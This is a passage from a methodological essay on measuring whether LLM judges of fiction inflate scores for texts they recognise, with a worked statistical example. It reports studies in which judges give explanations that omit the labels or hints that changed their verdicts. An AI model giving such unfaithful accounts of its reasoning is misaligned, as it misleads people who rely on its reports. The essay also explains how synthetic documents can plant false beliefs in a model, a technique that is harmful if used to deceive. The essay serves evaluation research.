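If the score for *Beloved* doesn't change after unlearning, there may be no recognition effect, or the unlearning may have failed. If the score falls, the model may have forgotten the novel's reputation or lost some of its ability to read lyrical prose. To distinguish between these two causes, the researcher can check whether scores for unfamiliar passages in a similar style fall as much, as in the test with altered passages.

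A more thorough method is to leave the material out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did with dangerous technical knowledge. For literature, a researcher would train one model with *Beloved* and everything written about it, and another without them. The models would have the same design, period and taste, apart from whatever the first learned from that material. But training both from scratch would be expensive, and the researcher would have to find every review, syllabus and student essay that discusses the novel.

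### Suppressing the signal of recognition

A less drastic approach leaves the knowledge in place and interferes with its use. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for signs inside a model that it recognises a name. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They scored each feature by how well it separated known names from unknown ones in the type of entity where it did worst, then chose the feature with the highest score. The chosen feature therefore had to work for every type tested, not only for films, say. The best features came from the model's middle layers.

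Changing the strength of these features could also make the model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about names it didn't.

A literary test could use the features in two ways, though neither seems to have been tried. It could detect unstated recognition by checking whether the features activate while the model reads a passage whose author it never mentions. It could also suppress the features and score the passage again. If famous passages then lose, say, 0.6 points and unseen passages lose nothing, recognition was probably raising the famous passages' scores.

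The main obstacle is that the known features respond to names, and a blind passage doesn't name its author. They might respond to a character's name, such as Sethe in *Beloved*, or not respond at all. A researcher would probably have to find a new feature by comparing passages the model can identify with passages it can't, then test it on other authors to check that it isn't just detecting old or elaborate prose.

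Even a good feature might represent only the model's confidence that it knows something. Suppressing it could stop the model from naming Morrison without weakening the link between her sentences and praise. A fall in the score would therefore be more informative than no change.

### Planting a reputation

The cleanest experiment would give a reputation to texts that have none. It is still a proposal, but the training method it needs already exists.

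A researcher takes 40 unpublished stories and two copies of one open model. Copy A learns from invented reviews that praise stories 1 to 20 and dismiss stories 21 to 40. Copy B learns the reverse. Both copies then score all 40 stories blind. With invented results:

| Judge | Stories 1–20 | Stories 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 7.3 (praised) | 6.5 (dismissed) |
| Copy B | 6.1 (dismissed) | 6.9 (praised) |

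Stories average 7.1 when praised and 6.3 when dismissed, so the effect is 0.8 points. Differences in quality between the stories can't explain it, because every story contributes one score to each average. A difference in strictness between the copies can't explain it either. Copy A is 0.4 points more generous overall, which raises the gap to 1.2 for the first 20 stories and lowers it to 0.4 for the others, so the two errors cancel in the average.

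The 0.8 points are the difference between a good reputation and a bad one. The recognition effect compares a recognised text with an unrecognised one, so measuring it requires a third copy of the model, trained on the same number of reviews of other stories. If that copy gives these 40 stories an average of 6.6, praise adds 0.5 points and dismissal takes away 0.3.

The model must also be able to connect the reviews with an unsigned story, which it can't do if they mention only a title and an author, so the reviews should describe the plot and quote some sentences. The favourable and unfavourable reviews of a story should use the same quotations and plot details, so that the text is equally familiar to both copies and only the verdict differs. After the scoring, the researcher asks each copy to identify the stories. The reviews should have little or no effect on the scores of stories that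 neither copy can identify. If the effect on those stories is large, something other than recognition is causing it.

### Will the reviews take hold?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly a model accepts invented facts. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, and then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs.

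This is encouraging, because a blind score would also use the planted knowledge indirectly. Document variety mattered most for such uses. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of a single account, it answered direct questions about the claim just as well but applied the claim much less elsewhere. A planted reputation should therefore appear in reviews, interviews, syllabuses and prize reports rather than in 10,000 versions of one review.

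The method worked worst for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. A review of an unknown story doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so it should be among the easier things to plant.

The claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. At 10,000 documents per story for each verdict, the experiment needs 800,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000, so writing the reviews would cost around $1,600, before any training. They usually planted one claim at a time, but for one test they trained 40 claims into a single copy of a smaller model.

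A cheaper version would use one model and switch the reputation on and off in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts appear in a marked block of its instructions. The trained model accepted these facts more readily than an ordinary model did, but gave them up more easily under argument than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This weakness may not matter here, since nobody argues with a literary judge while it scores. But a reputation in the prompt works much like a label, so it would be a weaker imitation of knowledge learned in training.

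A larger uncertainty in both versions is whether planting a reputation will change the model's scores. Slocum and colleagues planted facts and note that they did not study beliefs about values. A model might learn as a fact that a story won a prize, or that critics think it magnificent, yet not share that judgement or score the story any higher. The researcher should collect title-only scores after training. If those don't differ between praised and dismissed stories, the planting has failed, and equal blind scores would not show whether reputation matters.

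### Planted praise and decades of criticism

Even if a model learns a planted reputation, it may not affect the model's judgement in the way the reputation of *Beloved* does. Real criticism is spread throughout the training data, critics disagree, and later writers imitate the books they admire. The planted reviews all agree, and the model learns them in a short period at the end of training.

That burst could make a judge respond more strongly to a planted reputation than to one it had acquired normally. Slocum and colleagues found that without precautions, a trained model brought up its new fact in answer to unrelated questions. They reduced this by adding an equal amount of ordinary web text to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in the model's internal activity,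 and that measures to reduce them can also affect how strongly the model accepts the new fact. The researcher can look for general damage by comparing how the trained copies and the original model score a separate set of stories that no review mentions.

The effect could also be too small, because invented reviews can't reproduce how critics and imitators shape a model's whole idea of good prose. Prestige may also work differently. Slocum and colleagues' false facts took hold equally well whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and respected, invented, or removed altogether. If reviews behave the same way, praise from a famous critic will count for no more than praise from a stranger, and the number of reviews will matter more than who wrote them.

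Varying the reviews would make the experiment more realistic. The researcher could plant 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents for different stories, and have a fifth of the critics disagree with the rest. If the effect stops growing after 10,000 documents, decades of criticism are less likely to produce a far larger effect through volume alone.

The test could also vary the kind of praise. Some stories could receive only prizes and compliments, while others receive interpretations that point out, for example, how the last scene echoes the first. If prizes and compliments alone raise a story's score, prestige has contaminated the judgement. If only the interpretations raise scores, the model may have learned to see something that is really in the story, much as Ann Snitow did when other critics changed her mind about *Beloved*.

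The precision depends on the number of training runs as well as the number of stories. If the gap between a story's two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 40 stories give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 around an effect of 0.8. But those scores all come from one pair of trained copies, and the reviews might affect another pair more or less strongly. Training four pairs, each with a new random choice of which stories to praise, would show how much the result depends on the training.

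To relate the result to real books, the researcher can compare title-only scores. Suppose planted praise raises a story's blind score by 0.5 points and puts its title-only score 2 points above an invented title's. If the same model scores the title *Beloved* 3.5 points above an invented title, then by proportion the book's reputation would add about 0.9 points to its blind score. This estimate is much rougher than the 0.5, because it assumes that planted and real reputations carry over from title-only to blind scores at the same rate, which the experiment can't test.

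## Testing whether the commentary comes from the page

An LLM judge usually explains its score, and a writer or editor may rely on the explanation more than on the number. The score and the explanation can be wrong independently. A judge might give a page of *Beloved* the same score as blind readers do but justify it with an interpretation learned from critics, which a test of the scores would miss. It might also add two points for the author's fame and then justify the total with accurate remarks about rhythm and imagery. Checking those remarks against the page would not reveal the added points.

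### Why a judge's reasons are weak evidence

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful, and researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies of judges' explanations had checked them for coherence or stability, but not for faithfulness.

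*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a practical test: change one thing in the prompt, then check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. LLM judges of fiction do badly on this test because labels change their verdicts, but their explanations almost never mention the labels.

Models that reason at length before answering reveal more about what influenced them, but often only in the reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. A tester should therefore keep the reasoning wherever the developer makes it available. Even then, the measured rate depends on the classification method. Two automatic methods gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same material.

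Counting how often a judge mentions Morrison can overstate or understate her influence on its judgement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, for example, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's stated ethnicity in 46% of its reasons when judging factual answers, but the label produced no consistent preference.

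A judge can also change its reasons without changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small open models two paraphrases of the same summary, with and without labels for their supposed source. When the verdict stayed the same, Mistral-7B's explanation matched the stereotype of the label about 43% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's did so 25% to 35% of the time. The other three models' explanations rarely did. The study also reports that all five models rewrote their explanations heavily, with difference scores of 0.75 to 0.81. Those scores are hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on the same scale.

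Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges quote evidence first and score only from those notes. When they showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges using the ordinary method changed about 80% of their verdicts, while judges that had quoted evidence first changed between 5% and 22%. This method would make a literary judge's commentary easier to check, but it would not stop the judge from recognising the text, because the judge reads the whole page before choosing what to quote.

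*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for reasons may itself alter the decision. Collecting some scores without commentary would show whether they differ from scores given with it.

### Who is speaking?

A study of a simpler literary task shows how to separate memory from reading. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3 8b which character speaks each line of dialogue in 28 English novels. It identified the speaker correctly for 90.6% of the lines in the first 22 novels and 88.5% in the other six. BookNLP+, an older specialised program, was correct for 78.5% and 79.2%.

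Llama could have memorized the novels or the annotations, which are the published answers. For a literary judge, criticism is the equivalent of the annotations. A model may have learned what critics concluded about a page without memorizing the page.

To test memory of the novels, Michel and colleagues changed the speaker's name. In Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, for example, Captain Wentworth became Captain Stone. A model that answers "Stone" is using the passage, and one that answers "Wentworth" is using its memory. For *Pride and Prejudice*, Llama gave the new name 59% of the time and the original 23%, even though the researchers named the book in the prompt and told the model it had seen the text in training. Across the novels, a tendency to use the passage correlated with better results on the main task (0.52), but a tendency to use memory hardly did (0.09).

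The choice of memory test mattered a good deal. An earlier version of the study, *A Realistic Evaluation of LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024), gave the model only a quotation and the name of the person addressed, and asked who was speaking. Success on this test had a correlation of 0.41 with success on the main task. Llama got 91.9% right on the five novels it remembered best and 83.2% on the five it remembered least. The earlier version concluded that memory clearly affected the results, while the later one concluded that memory did not explain them. A tester should use more than one measure of memory before ruling it out as an explanation.

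The annotations for the first 22 novels were published before Llama's cutoff date, and those for the other six after it. Michel and colleagues matched each of the six with one of the first 22 that Llama had memorised about as well, then compared how well Llama predicted the annotations. They found no significant difference, though a comparison of six pairs would detect only a large one.

Finally, they annotated a novel published after the cutoff. Llama-3 8b got 97.9% right, and the larger 70b version made three mistakes in 1,442 quotations. So the models can do the task without having seen the book. But this doesn't show that memory contributed nothing to the other results, because the new novel was much easier. BookNLP+ scored 98.5% on it, about 20 points more than on the older books. Llama-3 8b had led BookNLP+ by 9 to 12 points on those books, and that lead disappeared on the new novel.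 Memory may have provided the lead, or the new novel may have been too easy for one to show. A test of commentary therefore needs unseen texts as difficult as the famous ones.

Commentary has no right answers to check against, but a tester can create cases where a judge relying on memory would comment differently from one relying on the page.

### Change a feature and look for the same praise

Suppose a judge praises a story for "long, unbroken sentences that move like the tide". The tester splits those sentences into short ones and asks for a new commentary in a fresh session. If the judge still praises the long sentences, that praise did not come from the page.

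One run proves little, so the tester should repeat both versions. If the praise appears in 18 of 20 commentaries on the original and 2 of 20 on the edited version, the judge is responding to the sentences. If it appears in 18 and 15, it mostly isn't. The scores add a second piece of information:

| | Score falls after the edit | Score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Praise disappears | The judge noticed the feature and probably valued it | The judge noticed the feature, but it hardly affected the score |
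| Praise remains | The edit mattered, but the comment does not describe the page | The comment does not describe the page, and the feature hardly affected the score |

Moëll's judge belongs in the top right if it stopped praising the vocabulary once the unusual words had gone, since its score barely fell.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test for chatbots, with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" had caused a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, but none made it easier to predict what an edit would do, so for now making the edit is the better method.

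For a famous passage, the edit should be small. A large one might stop the judge from recognising the work, and the praise could disappear for that reason.

### Exchange the commentaries

Some commentary would suit almost any good page. To detect it, the tester takes two passages on similar subjects, such as a funeral and a wedding in the same fishing village, and removes names, quotations and plot details from the judge's comments. Readers then try to match each comment to its passage. If 40 readers each get a different pair of passages, guessing would produce about 20 correct answers, and would produce 27 or more only about 2% of the time.

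If readers can match each comment to its page, the comments are specific, but they may not have come from the page. A judge that recites what critics have written about the opening of *Beloved* will produce a comment that readers can easily match to it. The test is harder to pass this way if both pages come from the same novel. If the judge writes that "the past refuses to stay buried" about both pages, and readers can't tell which comment belongs to which page, the judge is describing the book's reputation or its general theme.

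### Compare the commentary with published criticism

A judge and a critic may make the same point because both have read the page carefully, so the tester needs to know how often readers who don't know the criticism make the same points. Suppose 7 of a judge's 10 points about a classic story appear in published criticism, but only 3 of 10 points from these readers do. The difference suggests that the judge borrowed from the critics, though it may just be a more expert reader.

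Mistakes that the judge shares with published criticism are better evidence that its commentary doesn't come from the page. If an influential essay calls the heroine's brother a sailor, but the extract plainly calls him a soldier, a judge that praises how the story handles "the sailor's return" almost certainly learned this from the essay or from someone who repeated it.

A tester could also compare the reasons a model gives when it sees only the text with those it gives when it sees only the author and title. Wang and Zhou had GPT-5-mini assess stories both ways, with written reasons, but their paper compares only the scores. Points that appear in both commentaries, but not in those of blind readers, are the ones to investigate first.

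### Mark what the extract cannot support

The most direct check is to split the commentary into separate claims and ask what a reader would need to know to make each one. Imagine an extract in which a woman lays two places for dinner and eats alone. A judge might make these claims about it:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "She lays a place that nobody uses." | The extract |
| "She is waiting for someone, or missing them." | An inference from the extract |
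| "The scene recalls the custom of laying a place for the dead." | General knowledge |
| "The place is for the son whose drowning she caused." | Knowledge of this novel |

Only the last claim is contamination. A judge could just as easily make the third about an unknown manuscript. A real example comes from Moëll's study, where DeepSeek R1, in its reasoning about Joan Didion's "Slouching Towards Bethlehem", mentioned both an allusion to Yeats and the essay's "canonical" status. Anyone who knows Yeats's poem could notice the allusion, but the essay's status depends on what other people have said about it.

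People should mark the commentaries, ideally two people for each, working only from the extract. An LLM may be too literal. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), an LLM judge marked down interpretations that went beyond the literal wording, even when people found them accurate. It also gave top marks to some that repeated the original's topic but interpreted very little. A tester who treats every inference as contamination would make the same mistake and reward commentary that only paraphrases.

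### Predict what an edit will do to readers

A judge that understands how a page works should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Suppose it criticizes the last sentence of a scene for explaining too much, and predicts that cutting the sentence would raise blind readers' average rating from 5.0 to 5.6. The tester gives the two versions to separate groups of blind readers. If the original averages 5.0 and the cut version 5.5, the criticism identified something that matters to readers, but if both average 5.0, it may have been stock writing advice.

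The model can't have learned the answers to this check from critics, because nobody has published readers' ratings of the edited page. The check needs a few dozen edits, including some that should make no difference, and a simple baseline, such as predicting no change every time. If the judge's predictions miss by 0.4 points on average and the baseline's miss by 0.3, the judge's comments are not much use for revision.

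Small edits are the best place to start. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped others predict its answers to altered questions, but helped less as the alterations grew. However, small edits may change ratings only slightly. If ratings vary as much as they did for the *Tonio* fragment in the Dutch blind test, reliably detecting a change of half a point takes about 100 readers for each version.

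This check measures whether the judge understands readers, not whether its reasons explain its own score. A judge could correctly predict how readers would respond to every edit and still score a passage one point higher because it recognised Morrison's work.

### Why agreement among judges doesn't help

If three models give *Beloved* a nine and offer similar reasons, it is tempting to treat them as three independent opinions. But all three have probably read the same critics. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such agreement is worth, using pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was already known. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

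*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

separate judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five open models two different prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5.

Better judges were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how difficult the pairs were for the open models made almost no difference. Using models from several companies therefore gives little protection against shared errors. Adding weaker open models to the strong ones produced more independent evidence, but the vote of the three strong models alone was still slightly more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

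Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, but it did not identify the cause either. Shared training was one of several possible explanations. For literature, the argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right. If every judge has learned to add a point for Morrison, the average of a hundred judges will include the same extra point.

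The agreement figures for SAGE, Wang and Zhou's system, are weaker evidence still. Wang and Zhou report more than 94% agreement between two evaluators, both GPT-5-mini, on their canonical, pulp and AI-written stories. According to the appendix, the second evaluator received the first's complete five-round assessment, although the main text describes it as independent, with no access to the first's output. Two scores also counted as agreeing if they were less than half a point apart on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scores were tightly bunched. The pulp stories' scores for emotional depth had a standard deviation of only 0.24, so two drawn at random from different stories would agree about 86% of the time. This calculation uses averages over four dimensions. Scores on a single dimension probably vary more, so they would agree by chance less often.

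SAGE's other reliability figure, 98.8%, is the share of scores that moved by less than 0.3 points between the fourth and fifth rounds. The fourth-round prompt told the model to adjust its confidence but not its scores, and the fifth asked it to confirm or revise them, so little change was to be expected. This consistency doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini was reading Kafka and Woolf or repeating their critics, because a model that repeated the critics would do so each time. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that agreement between two LLM evaluators cannot replace comparison with human experts.

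Disagreement between judges can be more useful than agreement. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can hide differences of opinion on subjective questions. If blind readers' scores for an experimental page range from 3 to 7 and every model gives it a 6, the models' scores miss an important fact about the page, which is that it divides readers.

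### When outside knowledge is fair

Human critics also rely on received opinion. Forbidding a judge to use anything outside the extract would sometimes make it a worse reader, because knowing the context can correct a reading. For example, someone who knows nothing about satire or about Ireland in 1729 could take Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends eating the children of the poor, as sincere.

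Whether a model may use what it already knows about a text depends on the task. If a student asks it to explain the opening of *Beloved*, it should draw on the plot, the history of slavery and the best criticism available, because the explanation would be worse without them. But it should distinguish what is on the page from what comes later in the novel, and name the critics whose interpretations it uses.

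The same knowledge makes the comparison unfair when an editor asks whether an unknown manuscript is as good as *Beloved*, because the manuscript has no critics to explain its puzzling details and the model doesn't know how it ends. The editor can make the comparison fairer by giving the model plot summaries of both books, or by asking it to argue for the most generous interpretation of each page before scoring either. Neither step removes what the model knows about *Beloved*, so the editor still needs to test for a recognition effect.

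Even in this comparison, a judge can fairly use its knowledge of other books. It needs that knowledge to notice that the manuscript's haunted house and murdered child closely follow Morrison's, and to count that against the manuscript's originality.

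## A complete test, worked through with numbers

Suppose a committee awards a prize for unpublished novels, but withholds it in any year when no entry is as good as the published classics. The committee receives 600 entries and wants a language model to score extracts from the entries and the classics on the same ten-point scale. To check whether it can trust the comparison, it combines the methods from the earlier sections into one test. The committee and its results are invented, but a real test could follow the same steps.

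### The claim and the smallest effect that matters

The committee writes down a claim that could turn out to be false: when this version of the model scores 400-word extracts with this prompt, recognition changes the average score of a classic by less than half a point. "The model is unbiased" would be too vague to test.

The committee chose half a point as its threshold after a trial run with last year's entries. Moving the classics' average by half a point changed whether anyone would have won, but a quarter of a point did not. Medical researchers choose thresholds in a similar way. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, where the smallest difference that matters is 9 mm because patients start to say they feel slightly better at that point. The committee has to choose its threshold before it sees any scores, so that it can't pick one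 that gives the answer it wants.

The claim covers effects in both directions. If recognition lowered the classics' scores by half a point, they would be too easy to beat.

### Preparing the passages

The committee pairs famous passages with obscure ones that blind readers rate about equally, using only one passage per author. A model from a different family than the judge then mildly alters every passage. Fifty readers rate each version, and no reader sees both versions of a passage.

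The readers answer the same question as the model, on the same scale. Researchers often neglect this. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three studies of LLM judges that used a well-known set of human ratings of news summaries. The human raters had scored fluency from 1 to 5, seeing five summaries at a time. The three studies also used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and only one gave its judge the original definition of fluency.

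The original and altered versions also need identical layouts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, four of the models scored between 0.40 and 0.76. If the model that alters the text adds even one heading, the judge may respond to the heading instead of the prose.

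The committee then runs the recognition checks on both versions of every passage, in separate sessions from the scoring. It finishes the list of recognised passages before anyone looks at the scores. The judge's own comments can't replace these checks, because judges rarely mention what influenced them.

Finally, the committee adds ten passages that it has deliberately made much worse, to check that the judge responds to the text at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 493 pairs of medical answers, each with one answer written to meet a stated criterion and one written to violate it. The model's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. If the committee's judge were that insensitive, a famous passage would lose few points whether or not recognition mattered.

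### How many pairs?

The result for each pair is a single number:

*D* = (judge's loss on famous − judge's loss on obscure) − (readers' loss on famous − readers' loss on obscure).

This is the excess loss from the test with altered passages, minus any extra damage that readers noticed.

In a pilot with 20 other pairs, *D* had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The committee wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a point with a two-sided 5% test, so it needs

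*n* = (2.8 × 1.2 / 0.5)² ≈ 45.2,

which it rounds up to 46 pairs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same reasoning for comparing two models on the same questions, and one of his examples needs 969 questions. The committee needs far fewer pairs because half a point is large compared with the spread of its results. Detecting a quarter of a point would take 181 pairs.

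The pilot had only 20 pairs, so its estimate of the standard deviation is rough. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9, which would require 27 pairs in the main test, to 1.75, which would require 97. I would recalculate the standard deviation after the first 30 pairs of the main test, without looking at the average, and recruit more readers if necessary.

### Why more runs don't replace more texts

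The judge scores each of the 184 texts ten times, each time in a new session with web search and memory off. The runs are in random order, which matters even with separate sessions because the company might update the model during the test. If the committee scored all the originals before the update and all the altered versions after it, any change in scores caused by the update would look like an effect of recognition.

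Repeating the runs reduces only one source of error. Suppose the score for a single text has a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run, which is a variance of 0.25. Each *D* uses four texts, so with *K* runs per text the noise adds 1/*K* to its variance. The other 1.34 comes from differences between pairs and from the readers:

variance of *D* = 1.34 + 1/*K*.

| Runs per text | Standard deviation of *D* | Pairs needed |
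|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 53 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 46 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 43 |
| Unlimited | 1.16 | 43 |

Going from one run to ten reduces the number of pairs needed by 28, but going from ten to a hundred reduces it by only three more. Repeated runs on the same passages don't show the committee how the judge would treat other passages.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same limit on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model. They also give a formula for the most economical number of runs, which here becomes

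*K* = √( (1 / 1.34) × (cost of a pair / cost of one run) ),

where one run means scoring all four texts once. If the readers for a pair cost 500 times as much as one run, the best number is about 19. That would save only two pairs compared with ten runs, so the exact number hardly matters.

Treating 46 pairs with ten runs each as 460 independent results would be a serious mistake, because it would make the committee's interval about two and a half times too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found an error of about a factor of two with five runs per problem.

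The committee should test the model at the temperature it will use for the prize. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn random noise into fixed differences between questions, which repetition can't reduce. If the judge gives a score without reasons and its token probabilities are available, the committee can instead remove the noise by calculating the expected score. For example, a judge that gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40% has an expected score of 8.4, and the committee doesn't need to repeat the question.

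### Why each author appears only once

If the judge especially favours Woolf, it will probably favour every passage of hers. Ten pages of Woolf are therefore weaker evidence about classics in general than one page from each of ten authors. The formula for judges that share errors applies here, with pairs by one author in place of judges. Suppose the committee had used ten pairs from each of five authors, and results for the same author had a correlation of 0.3. Each author's ten pairs would count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent pairs, so all 50 would count as only about 14.

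*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Each test used 100 school maths problems. A model's score varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variations on each of ten templates.

Statistical corrections work badly with very few sources. In Qiu's data, a method that should have captured the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time when programming tasks came from only two code repositories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that the usual intervals can fail on small sets of related questions. Collecting more authors at the start is easier than repairing the analysis later.

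The one exception is when the committee will only ever compare entries with the same five classics. It then doesn't need to know about other authors, so many passages from those five books would be the right sample.

### The results

These are the committee's invented averages:

| | Famous | Obscure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, original | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Readers, altered | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
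| Judge, original | 8.3 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Judge, altered | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Recognised, original | 36 of 46 | 0 of 46 | |
| Recognised, altered | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 | |

The judge's scores fell by 1.3 points for famous passages and 0.5 for obscure ones, a difference of 0.8. Readers found 0.1 points more damage in the famous passages, so the average *D* is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.1.

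Recognition is therefore very likely raising the classics' scores. The interval includes 0.5, so the committee can't tell whether the effect is large enough to matter. The model fails the test because passing required the committee to show that the effect was smaller than half a point.

The 0.7 is an average over all 46 famous passages, including ten that the judge never recognised. Alteration stopped recognition in 32 of the 46, or 70%, so the effect on a passage that the judge recognises is about 0.7 divided by 0.70, or one point. Consistent with this, *D* averaged 0.9 for the 36 recognised passages and 0.0 for the other ten, though with only ten passages the 0.0 could be off by 0.9 in either direction.

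Suppose *D* had been 0.3 instead, with an interval of −0.1 to 0.7. Many researchers would report "no significant effect" and recommend the model. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes this inference as a common mistake, because a non-significant result can also come from a test that is too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. In the simplest version, the committee approves the model only if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A *D* of 0.1 with an interval of −0.2 to 0.4 would pass, but the result above would fail because its interval extends to 0.7.

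Approving a model can take more pairs than detecting an effect. If the true effect were zero, the model would have about a 75% chance of passing with 46 pairs and an 80% chance with 50. If the true effect were 0.2, which is small enough to be acceptable, the chance of passing with 46 pairs would be only about 50%, and raising it to 80% would take about 100 pairs.

### A regression on the original scores

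The committee can also look for a recognition effect without using the altered versions. For the 92 original passages, it fits

judge's score = *a* + *b* × *H* + *c* × *T* + *d* × *R*.

*H* is the blind readers' rating of the passage minus their average rating across passages. *T* is the title-only score minus the average score for invented titles. *R* is 1 if the judge recognised the passage and 0 if it did not.

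| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Score for an average passage with no reputation that the judge does not recognise | 7.4 | 7.1 to 7.7 |
| *b* | Extra points for each point that readers add | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| *c* | Extra points for each point of title-only score, if *H* and *R* are the same | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| *d* | Extra points for recognised passages, if *H* and *T* are the same | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 |

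The estimate of *d* compares passages that the judge recognised with others that it didn't, so it isn't a direct measure of the recognition effect. Recognised passages may differ in ways that the readers' ratings don't capture. A judge may find distinctive prose easier to recognise and also like it more, in which case *d* would be positive even if recognition itself had no effect.

Noise in the readers' ratings can also produce a positive *d*. Suppose recognised passages really are 0.8 points better, the judge scores quality perfectly, and recognition has no effect. If only 70% of the variation in ratings within each group reflects real quality, the regression will correct for only 70% of the difference. It will wrongly attribute the rest to recognition:

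0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24 points.

More passages will narrow the interval around 0.24 but won't fix this. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days and controlled for people's impressions of the heat instead of the actual temperature. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of the simulations.

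Westfall and Yarkoni also found that the false alarms were most common when the measures were moderately reliable. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this to an assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. When only the control variable contains error, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false association. The committee could therefore make *d* more trustworthy by using more readers per passage. Matching helps too, since new readers found a difference of only 0.1 points between the committee's famous and obscure passages.

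The equation also adds the same *d* for every recognised book, though recognising *Beloved* should help more than recognising a novel with a mediocre reputation. The committee could add a term for *R* × *T*, but with only ten famous passages that the judge didn't recognise, the estimate would be very imprecise. I would treat the regression as a check on the main result, and here the two roughly agree.

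### Other patterns and what to do next

The committee's result fits the first row of this table. Other combinations would need a different response:

| Pattern | What it suggests | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous passages lose more, and recognition falls | Recognition raises scores | The alteration did damage that readers missed | Change only identifying details in one copy and only neutral details in another |
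| Both groups lose equally, and recognition falls | Little or no recognition effect | Scores are stuck near the top of the scale | Repeat with pairwise comparisons |
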